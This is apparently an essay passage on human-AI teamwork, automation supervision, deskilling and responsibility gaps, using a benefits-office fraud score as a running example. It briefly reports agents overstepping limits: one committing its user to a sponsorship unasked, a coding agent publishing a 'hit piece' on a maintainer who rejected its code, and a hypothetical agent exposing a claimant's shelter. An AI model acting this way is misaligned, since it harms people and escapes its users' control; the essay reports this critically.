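Engineers who study teamwork have asked how a machine would have to behave for people to work well with it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with what people need from one another. They have to enter into a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give warning before dropping out. They have to be able to predict one another's actions, and to redirect them when conditions change. They also need common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

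Common ground takes constant work. At an Army exercise, Klein and colleagues watched a brigade commander phone a staff member to make sure the staff member had noticed a critical event on a large shared display. Everyone had the same information, but the commander couldn't tell from the display who had noticed it.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. Besides entering into the Compact and being predictable and directable, an agent would have to model what its partners are doing, make its own status and intentions obvious, and interpret its partners' signals. It would also have to negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention and limit the effort spent on coordination. Aircraft automation of the time failed to meet several of these requirements. It could compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who might discover the problem only when the automation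 was close to its limits and about to hand back control.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought no existing or near-term automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They hoped some future agents might be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be. In *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, Stefik (2024) judged that AI still did not meet their ten challenges.

Some of them now look much easier. Agents can describe a plan in ordinary language, accept a correction and ask what the user wants, none of which the cockpit automation of 2004 could do. Predictability may have become harder to achieve, as Klein and colleagues feared it might if agents became more adaptable. Heyneman had no reason to expect a sponsorship deal. In another case that Yao discusses, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personalised "hit piece" after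 its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to write code and blog posts, and had not read the post before it was published.

As a partial remedy, Klein and colleagues described letting people set limits on an agent's behaviour and change them while it runs. A rule against spending money without approval would have saved Heyneman a lot of trouble, but only if he had thought to set it before going to bed.

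One of their requirements is that teammates direct one another, so a machine that was fully a teammate would sometimes direct the person. In a benefits office, software might tell the caseworker which file to open next and when to stop reading it, which is close to what Doctorow calls a reverse centaur. That requirement should make supporters of the ethical principle hesitate, because the principle needs control to run mainly from the person to the machine. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, come closer to the principle by asking that users be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need. A well-made tool could meet both demands without having intentions.

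### Real and false peers

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) that even a machine that coordinated perfectly might be the wrong kind of thing to call a collaborator.

1. Calling two parties collaborators assumes that they have similar status, or behave as if they had. Both must be capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility.
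2. Current AI systems lack that status. A machine may have a good deal of freedom in how it pursues its ends, but at least one human always chooses the ends.
3. The human who chooses them may have different interests from the person working with the machine. Most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer, so AI at work is mainly an extension of capital and not of labour.
4. Respect for human dignity and the principle of transparency may require a sharp distinction between real peers and false ones.
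5. People should therefore be wary of presenting a designed product as a collaborator.

The first premise looks too strong. A surgeon can operate with a student, and a father can bake a cake with his four-year-old, although neither pair shares responsibility equally. Evans, Robbins and Bryson could answer that the student and the child can at least intend to do something with another person, and that this is similar enough. In that case the premise raises the same question as Bratman's commitment to the joint activity. The phrase "or behave as if" also allows for a machine whose behaviour is good enough.

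AI agents cast doubt on the second premise. Nobody seems to have chosen the goal of attacking a software maintainer, unless choosing an open-ended task means choosing whatever goals the agent derives from it. But this doesn't support calling machines peers, because a product that departs from its owner's purposes is out of control, and being out of control doesn't give it the standing of a colleague.

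The third premise is the strongest because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. Suppose the benefits office renames the fraud-risk score "Sam", gives it a friendly face and introduces it to the caseworkers as a new member of the team. Managers still decide how high a score has to be before Sam recommends withholding payment, and they may have set the level to save money. A caseworker might nevertheless assume that Sam shares her aim of paying people what they are entitled to. A human colleague works for the same managers and doesn't choose the office's aims either, but he can disagree with them, tell her so and join the same union. The office would still own Sam even if engineers built a version that met all of Bratman's conditions.

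This also makes the appeal to transparency and dignity more specific. The friendly face misleads the caseworker about whose interests she is dealing with, and the office is asking her to trust something it controls as she would trust a colleague. Ordinary talk of working "with" a program neither misleads her in this way nor asks for that trust, so the argument applies most strongly against products that imitate a person.

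### Whose labour it is

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, notes that to collaborate is to labour together, and asks whose labour makes up the AI's share. Most software involves two parties, the maker and the user. Adobe's programmers get pay and credit for Photoshop, as designers do for what they make with it. AI usually adds a third party, the people who label the examples from which the system learns. The system replays their judgements, so calling it a collaborator gives it credit that belongs to the labellers.

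He illustrates the point with Antoine, an enslaved gardener on a Louisiana plantation, who worked out how to graft pecan trees and developed a nut with a shell thin enough to crack by hand. A later owner of the plantation entered the nuts in the 1876 Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia, where they won an award. Sarkar says data labelling comes nowhere near the suffering of the plantations, but he thinks that in both cases people enjoy a product at a distance from those who did the work.

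Sarkar collects reports of poor pay and working conditions among the people who label data for AI. The Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT's filters earned less than $2 an hour, and the job, which one described as "torture", left many of them with lasting mental health problems. Other workers, from Kenya to the Philippines, made less than $30 a week. TikTok moderators, whom Sarkar treats as part of the same industry, had to review up to 1,000 videos a day, sometimes in languages they didn't know, so they watched them at three times normal speed. At Infolks, an Indian labelling company, starting pay was about $200 a month. New labellers in India often needed a degree, but they could be promoted only to managing labelling, and those who tried to move into machine learning were told they lacked the skills. This evidence comes from around 2021 to 2023, so it is a poor guide to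 current pay.

Some of the labellers were experts, including radiologists, farmers and wildlife patrollers, who labelled data for systems that would automate part of their own work. Interviews with the developers showed that they regarded these experts as little more than sources of data, and called them "lazy", "corrupt" and "non-compliant". Although the experts could have been collaborators in the full human sense, the developers chose to manage them as suppliers, using surveillance, incentives and penalties to try to improve the labels without discussing the work with them.

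Sarkar's evidence shows that labellers get little money and even less credit, but it doesn't show that the word "collaboration" is responsible. He grants that changing the terminology won't solve all of these problems, but thinks it can stop some of the harm. His preferred word, "tool", can hide labour just as well, as Latour's remark about the hammer suggests. If AI is called a tool, labellers get credit only if people remember to count them among the toolmakers.

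He also argues that the word is inaccurate. Nobody speaks of a carpenter-hammer collaboration, and an AI system doesn't behave like a human collaborator in every important respect. He based this partly on the fact that language models learned from text alone, without sight or touch. He expected that to change, and many models now learn from images and sound as well. AI's lack of commitment to a joint activity is a better reason to doubt that it can collaborate, because training on more kinds of data would not obviously supply that commitment.

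### Collaboration without shared intention

Yan (2025), in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, concedes that ideas such as shared understanding and the negotiation of meaning presuppose conscious subjects. He thinks AI may never be a partner in that sense but can still be a highly effective "functional collaborator". He describes four levels of AI involvement in learning. At the lowest, the AI is an adaptive instrument that, for example, plots a graph of global temperatures when a student asks for one. At higher levels it becomes a proactive assistant, then a co-learner, and finally a peer collaborator.

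Bratman's method unexpectedly lends this reply some support. He starts with what a shared intention does, such as coordinating people's plans and giving them a framework for bargaining, and then looks for states of mind that would do it. If software could do the same jobs by other means, refusing to call it a collaborator might seem pedantic.

But a collaborator's jobs take time, and a machine can appear to be doing them when it isn't. Heyneman's agent would have looked like an excellent collaborator at bedtime. *Talking Past the Machine* recommends that evaluators judge whether an interaction stays cooperative over its whole course. This standard matters most for a functional account, which relies on behaviour alone. Such an account also doesn't address ownership. A system could coordinate smoothly with the caseworker for hours while pursuing a target that she would reject if she knew about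 it.

A simpler reply is that the principle does not require the machine to be a partner. The caseworker can be an active collaborator while using a tool, because the term describes her part in the decision. She can also collaborate with other people through the tool, which is close to Sarkar's conclusion that human-AI collaboration is really collaboration between humans.

Only some of the people connected by an AI system are collaborators. A labeller in Kerala and a caseworker who uses the finished system have never heard of each other. Neither intends to do anything with the other or can respond to the other's plans, so on Bratman's account they are not acting together. Their relation is closer to that between a coffee picker and a coffee drinker, and the labeller is owed fair pay and acknowledgement. But the caseworker and the team that corrects the score can both intend that it should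 stop penalising people who flee violence, keep each other informed, and help when one of them gets stuck. When they do, they are engaged in shared cooperative activity, and the software is only what they are working on.

### If AI is only a tool

Most of the principle still holds on this reading. All six tests of the caseworker's role apply, because they concern what she does and what her office allows. The practical demands that Klein and colleagues made of agents also still apply, but to the people who design and buy them. The caseworker still needs to be able to predict the system, redirect it and see when it is running into problems.

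The caseworker has to stop thinking of the score as a colleague. A colleague who agrees with her has considered the claim and would be prepared to defend the decision. A score that matches her judgment is only the result of a calculation, so she can't count on it for loyalty or share the blame with it.

Calling an AI agent a "tool" can also mislead, because an agent can keep working while its user is asleep. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, in which a person controls the machine step by step, from arrangements in which the person sets the objective and an agent works out how to reach it. In that analysis, the important question about Davos is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or an approach the agent chose without consulting him.

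The same thing could happen in the benefits office. Suppose the caseworker has an agent that collects missing documents, and she asks it for proof of the claimant's last address. The agent sends a letter to that address, where the violent partner still lives, and mentions the shelter. The caseworker chose the objective and would have decided the claim with care, but the harm came from a step between the two. She needed to see the letter before it went out, whether the office calls the agent a tool or a teammate.

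## Why watching a machine is a weak safeguard

Seeing the letter before it went out would have helped the caseworker only if she had read it carefully. Suppose the agent has already drafted 300 letters for her without a mistake. She has claims waiting and this draft looks like the others, so she clicks "send" without reading it carefully, and the office can truthfully report that a person approved the letter.

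The main argument against relying on passive supervisors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People find it hard to stay alert for errors that rarely occur.
2. People defer to systems that are usually right.
3. Skills decay when people don't use them.
4. A supervisor is therefore least able to step in when it matters most.

The argument doesn't depend on supervisors being lazy. Researchers developed most of it by studying control rooms and cockpits, decades before officials began checking fraud-risk scores.

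### What is left for the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how the problem arises in industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators the rest. Mostly, the operators have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

For the first premise, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, relied on vigilance research, which studies how long people can keep noticing rare signals. Citing work Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is faulty. Having the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them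 in. A good control system may even make a growing fault harder to see by compensating for it, as aircraft automation did with ice on a wing, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to the benefits office, where the caseworker always has something new on her screen. She can still miss errors, because they are rare and she has only two and a quarter minutes for each claim. Suppose again that the program recommends holding 20 payments a day, and that one recommendation in 100 is wrong. She will see a wrong one about once a week, among 1,000 claims, and it will look like the rest. If the program improves until one in 500 is wrong, she will see one every five weeks.

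She could give the 20 flagged claims ten minutes each. That would take 200 of her 450 minutes and leave 83 seconds for each of the other 180.

Bainbridge also found it odd that an employer installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check them. He can't follow the calculations as fast as the computer performs them, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If his judgement wasn't good enough for the original decision, it is hard to see why he should trust it over the computer's answer. Bainbridge called this check "an impossible task". The caseworker is better placed, but only if she opens the file, where she can read a letter from a shelter that the program didn't take into account.

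### Why people defer

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, a failure to check the system enough, and on automation bias. The caseworker is complacent if she accepts a hold without opening the file. She shows automation bias if she opens the file, finds the letter from the shelter and holds the payment anyway because the score is high.

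Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency largely in terms of attention. It occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. They attend to the work that won't get done without them. When a system is visibly unreliable, they go back to checking it.

This makes complacency look more like a sensible policy with a bad side effect than a character flaw. If the score has been right 99 times out of 100, a caseworker who skips the check saves time on 99 claims and gets one wrong. She and the office benefit from the time saved, while the claimant suffers the consequences of the mistake.

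Parasuraman and Manzey found both failings in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor warnings reliably removed them. Adding a second reviewer may not help either, because people often make less effort when they share a task.

Older evidence complicates the role of workload. Bainbridge quoted a 1972 remark by Sinaiko that people seemed willing to let a computer assign most tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If being busy always made people complacent, we would expect roughly the opposite. A lower quota would give the caseworker time to check, but she might still spend it on something else.

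Whole institutions can also defer to a machine. A risk-assessment system came into use in Washington, D.C., in 2004, and it took 14 years for anyone to successfully challenge it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed the delay to a long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated the system.

### Better systems, worse supervision

As a system's errors become rarer, its supervisor trusts it more and gets less practice at doing the work herself. Zerilli and co-authors called this the "control problem" in 2019. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites their work as a reason to doubt that putting a human in the loop makes a system safe.

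Zerilli and co-authors argue that the most dangerous systems are right nearly all the time but still make enough mistakes to need supervision. People stay alert when they supervise a bad system, and an almost perfect system hardly needs supervising. Few drivers monitor their automatic gearbox, for example, and it does them no harm. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and co-authors would therefore generally let a machine take over a task only if it were considerably better at it than a proficient human expert.

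Worse supervision doesn't always mean worse decisions, however. Take an invented example with 1,000 recommendations:

| | System's errors | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| New system, much better | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| New system, somewhat better | 30 | 20% | 24 |

If *e* is the system's error rate and *d* is the share of errors that the supervisor detects, the rate of undetected errors is *e*(1 − *d*). A new system does harm overall only if *d* falls far enough to outweigh the fall in *e*. In the second row, the supervisor catches a much smaller share of errors, yet fewer claimants suffer. The control problem is therefore a stronger objection to relying on the supervisor than to using the system. In both of the lower rows, an office that buys a better program and still assumes its staff catch 80 per cent of the errors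 will misjudge its safety.

Ji objects that research on human control usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person the decision affects. The objection is fair, because even a perfectly alert caseworker works for the office, and the claimant still needs a way to question the decision herself.

### Losing the skill to take over

A supervisor who does notice that something is wrong then has to do the job herself, perhaps after months of watching a machine do it. Bainbridge compared experienced and inexperienced operators in a process plant. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level with as few adjustments as possible, and the output moves there smoothly. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far the other way and sends the output swinging around the target. Practice keeps the experienced operator's timing accurate, along with his gain,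 the size of his response to a given error (*K* in Birmingham and Taylor's equation). After a long spell of monitoring, he may control the plant like a beginner.

When the output swings, the operator also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last adjustment. Since he usually takes over only when something unusual has happened, he needs more skill than normal when he has less.

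Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge thought that an operator's understanding of a process develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching without practical exercises wouldn't be enough. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Some operators seem to have felt the loss. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

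The caseworker may be worse off than a plant operator in one respect, because she gets little feedback. If she withholds money from an honest claimant who never complains, nobody tells her she was wrong. When she stops reading files, she may lose practice in moral judgement as well as in spotting fraud.

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measures how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced systems for detecting polyps in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after, covering 1,443 patients in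 all.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher. That is six fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 100, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the centres over those months could have contributed to the fall. Differences in patients' age and sex can't explain it, even though patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, because adjusting for both factors made the fall slightly larger. The adjusted odds ratio for exposure to AI was 0.69, meaning that the odds of detection were 31 per cent lower after the change, compared with a ratio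 of about 0.73 from the raw rates. Other differences between the two periods might still explain the fall. According to the media release on Scimex, a science news site, the researchers stressed the limits of an observational design and called for further research.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Three months is a short time for experienced people to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to the software pointing things out, and searched less actively when it was off. In that case the study supports the second premise more than the third, and the doctors might recover quickly if they worked without AI for a while. In their conclusion, Budzyń and colleagues refer to an effect on the doctors' behaviour, which fits either explanation.

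The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". Doctors might learn from software that keeps showing them what they have missed. The third premise is well supported for people who stop doing a task, but it is much less certain that people who keep doing it with AI's help also lose the skill.

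### From watching to taking part

The ethical principle's alternative to watching is to have people take part. Bainbridge lends this some support. The paradox, as she put it, is that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Similarly, a caseworker who has been deciding claims all morning knows what an ordinary claim looks like.

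But the failure of watching is a reason to collaborate instead only if people who take part don't defer to the machine, which is doubtful. The Polish doctors took part, handling the camera and looking at the bowel themselves, and their unaided detection rate still fell. The complacent people in Parasuraman and Manzey's review were often busy with tasks of their own. Caseworkers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk model to help decide which calls to follow up. Virginia Eubanks writes in *Automating Inequality* that they were tempted to change their own estimates of risk to match the model's.

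People who take part can also make the opposite mistake. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI's estimates too little weight.

To be a better check on a program than someone who only watches it, a person has to form a view on the same question the program answers. A caseworker may spend all day interviewing claimants, correcting their addresses and writing to them about the outcome. If she relies on the program's score to judge fraud, she is no better a check on that score than someone who only watches.

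Checking a machine means doing some of the work twice. Bainbridge mentions a study that Ephrath reported in 1980, in which performance was worse with a computer's help. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. Other research she reviewed found that an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where the work was complex, while manual control was better for a single simple task. A machine's help seems to be most useful when people are busiest, which is also when they have the least time to check it.

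Collaboration is one alternative to watching, but there are others. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

An office can also restrict what the machine may decide. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries regardless of fault, handles around 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. In 2018 it planned a system, based on 12 million past claims, that would approve simple claims by itself, such as one for a cut that needed stitches. A claim for several severe injuries from a car crash would probably go to a member of staff. The system could not decline any claim. The worst it could do to claimants was pass their claims to a person, so nobody would need to watch it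 on their behalf.

The benefits office could copy this. The program would pay the 180 low-scoring claims and send the other 20 to the caseworker with no recommendation, giving her 22 minutes 30 seconds for each, ten times as long as before. But she would know the program had flagged every file on her desk, so she would start each one suspicious. The office could mix in 20 ordinary claims without telling her which they were, and she would still have 11 minutes 15 seconds for each of the 40.

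This arrangement violates the strongest form of the ethical principle, because the office would pay 160 people without anyone judging their claims. They have little reason to object. The office would bear the main risk, which is that some low-scoring claims are fraudulent.

### Making the reviewer's work better

When a person has to review a machine's recommendations, the design of her work can make her less likely to defer to them. Judging a case before she sees the recommendation prevents the easiest kind of deference, which is never forming a view of her own. She may still abandon that view afterwards, as the caseworkers in Allegheny County were tempted to do, and researchers still need to test how much judging first improves real decisions. An office could ask her to record her decision first and give a reason for any change. It would then at least know how often the recommendation changes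 her mind, and could check later whether the changes were improvements.

Judging each claim before seeing its score uses up the time the score was meant to save. If reading a file and deciding takes ten minutes, the caseworker gets through 45 claims a day, and the office needs between four and five people to do the work it now expects of one. Judging first is much more practical if only some claims reach her.

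Planted errors can measure how carefully a reviewer reads, and may also keep her alert. Zerilli and co-authors think this remedy is promising but needs more research. It makes a reliable system seem less reliable, so that people keep checking it. Bainbridge had warned against a very similar idea, artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because she thought the operator would stop trusting the computer.

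Both views are reasonable, and the right choice depends on the job. If the caseworker normally meets one wrong hold a week and her manager plants one a day, she will meet six a week and rightly conclude that she can't take a hold on trust. That distrust might endanger a pilot with a sound autopilot, but a caseworker is supposed to read the file before she stops someone's money. The manager should use closed cases, so that a planted error the caseworker misses can't delay anyone's payment. A few such cases a month might be enough to measure how well she catches errors, but would probably be too few to keep her checking.

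Accountability may also help. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that participants showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, though Parasuraman and Manzey did not regard this result as conclusive. What people are accountable for also matters, because a caseworker who has to justify every override, but never an acceptance, has a new reason to accept the machine's recommendations.

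Because people can stay vigilant for only about half an hour, they could rotate between monitoring and other work. This is harder in a control room, where the person taking over needs time to learn the state of the plant, perhaps as long as the watch itself. A caseworker reviewing claims can leave the screen and come back without losing much, because each claim is separate. Rotation would relieve the monotony but would not change how much she trusts the score.

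To preserve operators' skills, Bainbridge proposed that they control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't prepare people for faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

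The equivalent in the benefits office would be for the caseworker to spend an hour a day deciding claims without a score, which is six claims at ten minutes each. She would learn most if she later found out which of her decisions were right. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. An office with a very accurate score would therefore need that hour most, and its managers would probably find it hardest to justify.

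## Who answers for a decision made with a machine

Suppose the caseworker accepts the program's recommendation to hold the payment, and the claimant who fled her violent partner gets no money for three weeks. When she asks the office who is responsible, the caseworker says the program recommended the hold. The manager says a caseworker approved it, and the software company says it only sold the office a program that makes recommendations.

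Supporters of the human-in-the-loop principle claim that human involvement makes AI-assisted decisions accountable. According to Queen's University, when people delegate a decision, "responsibility does not disappear" but becomes harder to trace. Some philosophers think responsibility can disappear, and another worry is that it falls on the wrong person, usually whoever was nearest the machine.

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates with a scientist holding a tube of poison. If a fly in her eye makes her stumble and the poison kills her colleagues, she is causally responsible for their deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means others could fairly blame or punish her. She also has role responsibilities, which are the duties that come with her job, such as checking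 the tube for cracks. People are clearly causally responsible for what the benefits office did, since they built the program, bought it and pressed the button, so the dispute is about moral responsibility.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

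1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets these conditions. The operator does as long as the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer does if it has a defect.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so the manufacturer can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
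4. The operator can't either.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias thinks of a manual as transferring control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual, so if someone burns down his house with a candle, he alone is responsible, unless the candle exploded.

In one of Matthias's examples, a learning machine controls the lifts in an office tower and adapts to the traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible overall, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. The wait wasn't strictly a malfunction either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thought people were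 unlikely to give up such machines, so they would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets, and also considered whether the machine itself could be blamed. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and the more the aircraft learns for itself, the more blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but didn't choose the target. Sparrow argues that we can hold the aircraft responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can punish only what can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their officers' control but too immature to answer for what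 they do.

Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion than Matthias. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone should be answerable for killing them, so an army that can't meet this condition shouldn't use the weapon.

The fraud-risk score is a less extreme case. If the program stopped learning before the office bought it, its developers could have run it on old claims and noticed that every change of address raises the score. But Matthias doesn't think statistics settle the question. He argues that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that doesn't rule out errors. Similarly, the developers may know that one hold in 100 is wrong without knowing which one. Their responsibility therefore depends largely on whether they had to be able to predict the particular error, or only errors of that kind.

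Matthias doubts that a human checker would close the gap. He argues that human supervision is often impossible because the machine has better information than the person, works too fast to follow or would cost too much to supervise. In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, he adds that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machine. That isn't true of the benefits office, which has caseworkers and bought the program to save their time. Sparrow's reason for doubt fits the office better. He describes a fighter pilot who relies on software to identify hostile aircraft. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the software is wrong, it isn't clear that he is to blame. The caseworker who confirms a high score is in much the same position, since she is given no grounds for the score and has two and a quarter minutes to decide.

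### Answering for a risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that losing control of a machine is not enough to create a responsibility gap. Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, yet most people would hold her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. Likewise, the owner of a self-driving car can't know when or where it will hit someone, but he knows, or should have found out, that it might. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

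On this view, the managers bear much of the responsibility for the claimant's three weeks without money. They knew the score would sometimes be wrong, and they chose the score at which the program recommended a hold. They may never have thought about women moving between shelters, but they could easily have foreseen that some honest people move house often.

The epilepsy example is persuasive in large part because the driver seems reckless. If she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had declared her fit to drive, we would be much slower to blame her, even though she would still have known that a seizure was possible. Healthy drivers also know that they might kill someone. Knowingly taking a risk makes a person blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable, but someone who takes a reasonable risk can still have duties to anyone they hurt.

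*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that helps to separate these duties. After a machine causes harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, or nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility. The office could have tested the score well, set a sensible threshold and still hurt the claimant. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, but the office could still explain what happened, compensate her and correct the score.

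In practice, too many people are often responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else hadn't checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. It was difficult to work out how much each party was responsible for, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The three answers the claimant received have the same problem, since each is true but none clears the person who gave it.

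A machine can also reduce someone's share of the responsibility. In another of the chapter's examples, a soldier orders a drone to fire at a terror suspect, but a manufacturing defect makes the drone misidentify its target and the wrong man is killed. The soldier still bears some blame, but he is less responsible than if he had used a pistol. Similarly, the caseworker who confirms the hold is less responsible than if she had decided on it without a score.

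Some philosophers would assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, relies on the way the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. A benefits office has a hierarchy too, and its director could sign a statement accepting responsibility for every hold. That would give the claimant someone to write to and the director a reason to ask about errors. But signing wouldn't make the director deserve blame for something she couldn't have prevented, so the arrangement is better suited to providing explanations and compensation than to assigning blame.

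Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. In Danaher's summary, Tigard argues that if we can trace a machine's actions back to people, those people are responsible, and if we can't, it is a mistake to demand that anybody be responsible. The second claim is hard to accept when someone chose to use the machine, perhaps to save money. That choice makes the outcome different from a lightning strike, for which we hold nobody responsible.

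Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the disagreement to an older debate about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment and gratitude, so it may not be mainly about technology. This would explain how two philosophers can agree on every fact about the claimant's case and still disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap.

### When a gap might be welcome

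Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are a good thing. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option involves some wrong, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People can convince themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Each response has drawbacks. Facebook's content moderators, for example, decide which traumatic posts to remove so that the rest of us don't have to, and they suffer for it. People who take responsibility for such choices may face harsher blame than they deserve. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks we get the full benefit only if we don't look for a person to blame afterward.

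The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating is a choice. If hospital managers let a program divide their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegation puts some moral distance between the managers and the result. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may be right to send the dispute to an arbitrator, and that decision is separate from the arbitrator's ruling. But an arbitrator can answer for her ruling, whereas nobody can answer for the program's decision if the managers aren't responsible for it.

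Danaher restricts his claim to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also warns that people who delegate too often could lose the capacity for moral judgement. The claimant's case wouldn't qualify, because she is entitled to the money and the office can confirm this by reading a letter. Choosing which of two families gets the last place in a shelter is closer to what he has in mind. Even there, the official's distress can be useful, since having to turn a family away in person is a strong reason to press for more places.

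### Tracking and tracing

Most proposed solutions, according to Danaher, try to connect what machines do to human beings. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out an influential theory of this kind. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, where almost everyone favoured it but few people could say what it meant. They gave it two conditions:

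- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others can fairly hold her responsible for them.

The "system" here includes the people and rules around the machine. On this account, someone can control a system without operating it from moment to moment, and pressing a button every two minutes may not give a person any control over it.

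The fraud-risk score fails the tracking condition because it is the same whether a claimant moved three times in a year to claim benefits from several addresses or to escape a violent partner. The first is a reason to investigate, and the second is a reason to pay her quickly. Adding a caseworker who only confirms the score changes little, because the letter that would show the difference isn't on the caseworker's screen. When the caseworker reads the file first, the caseworker and the program together respond to the right reason, even though the score alone still doesn't. The program also improves once the team corrects the score.

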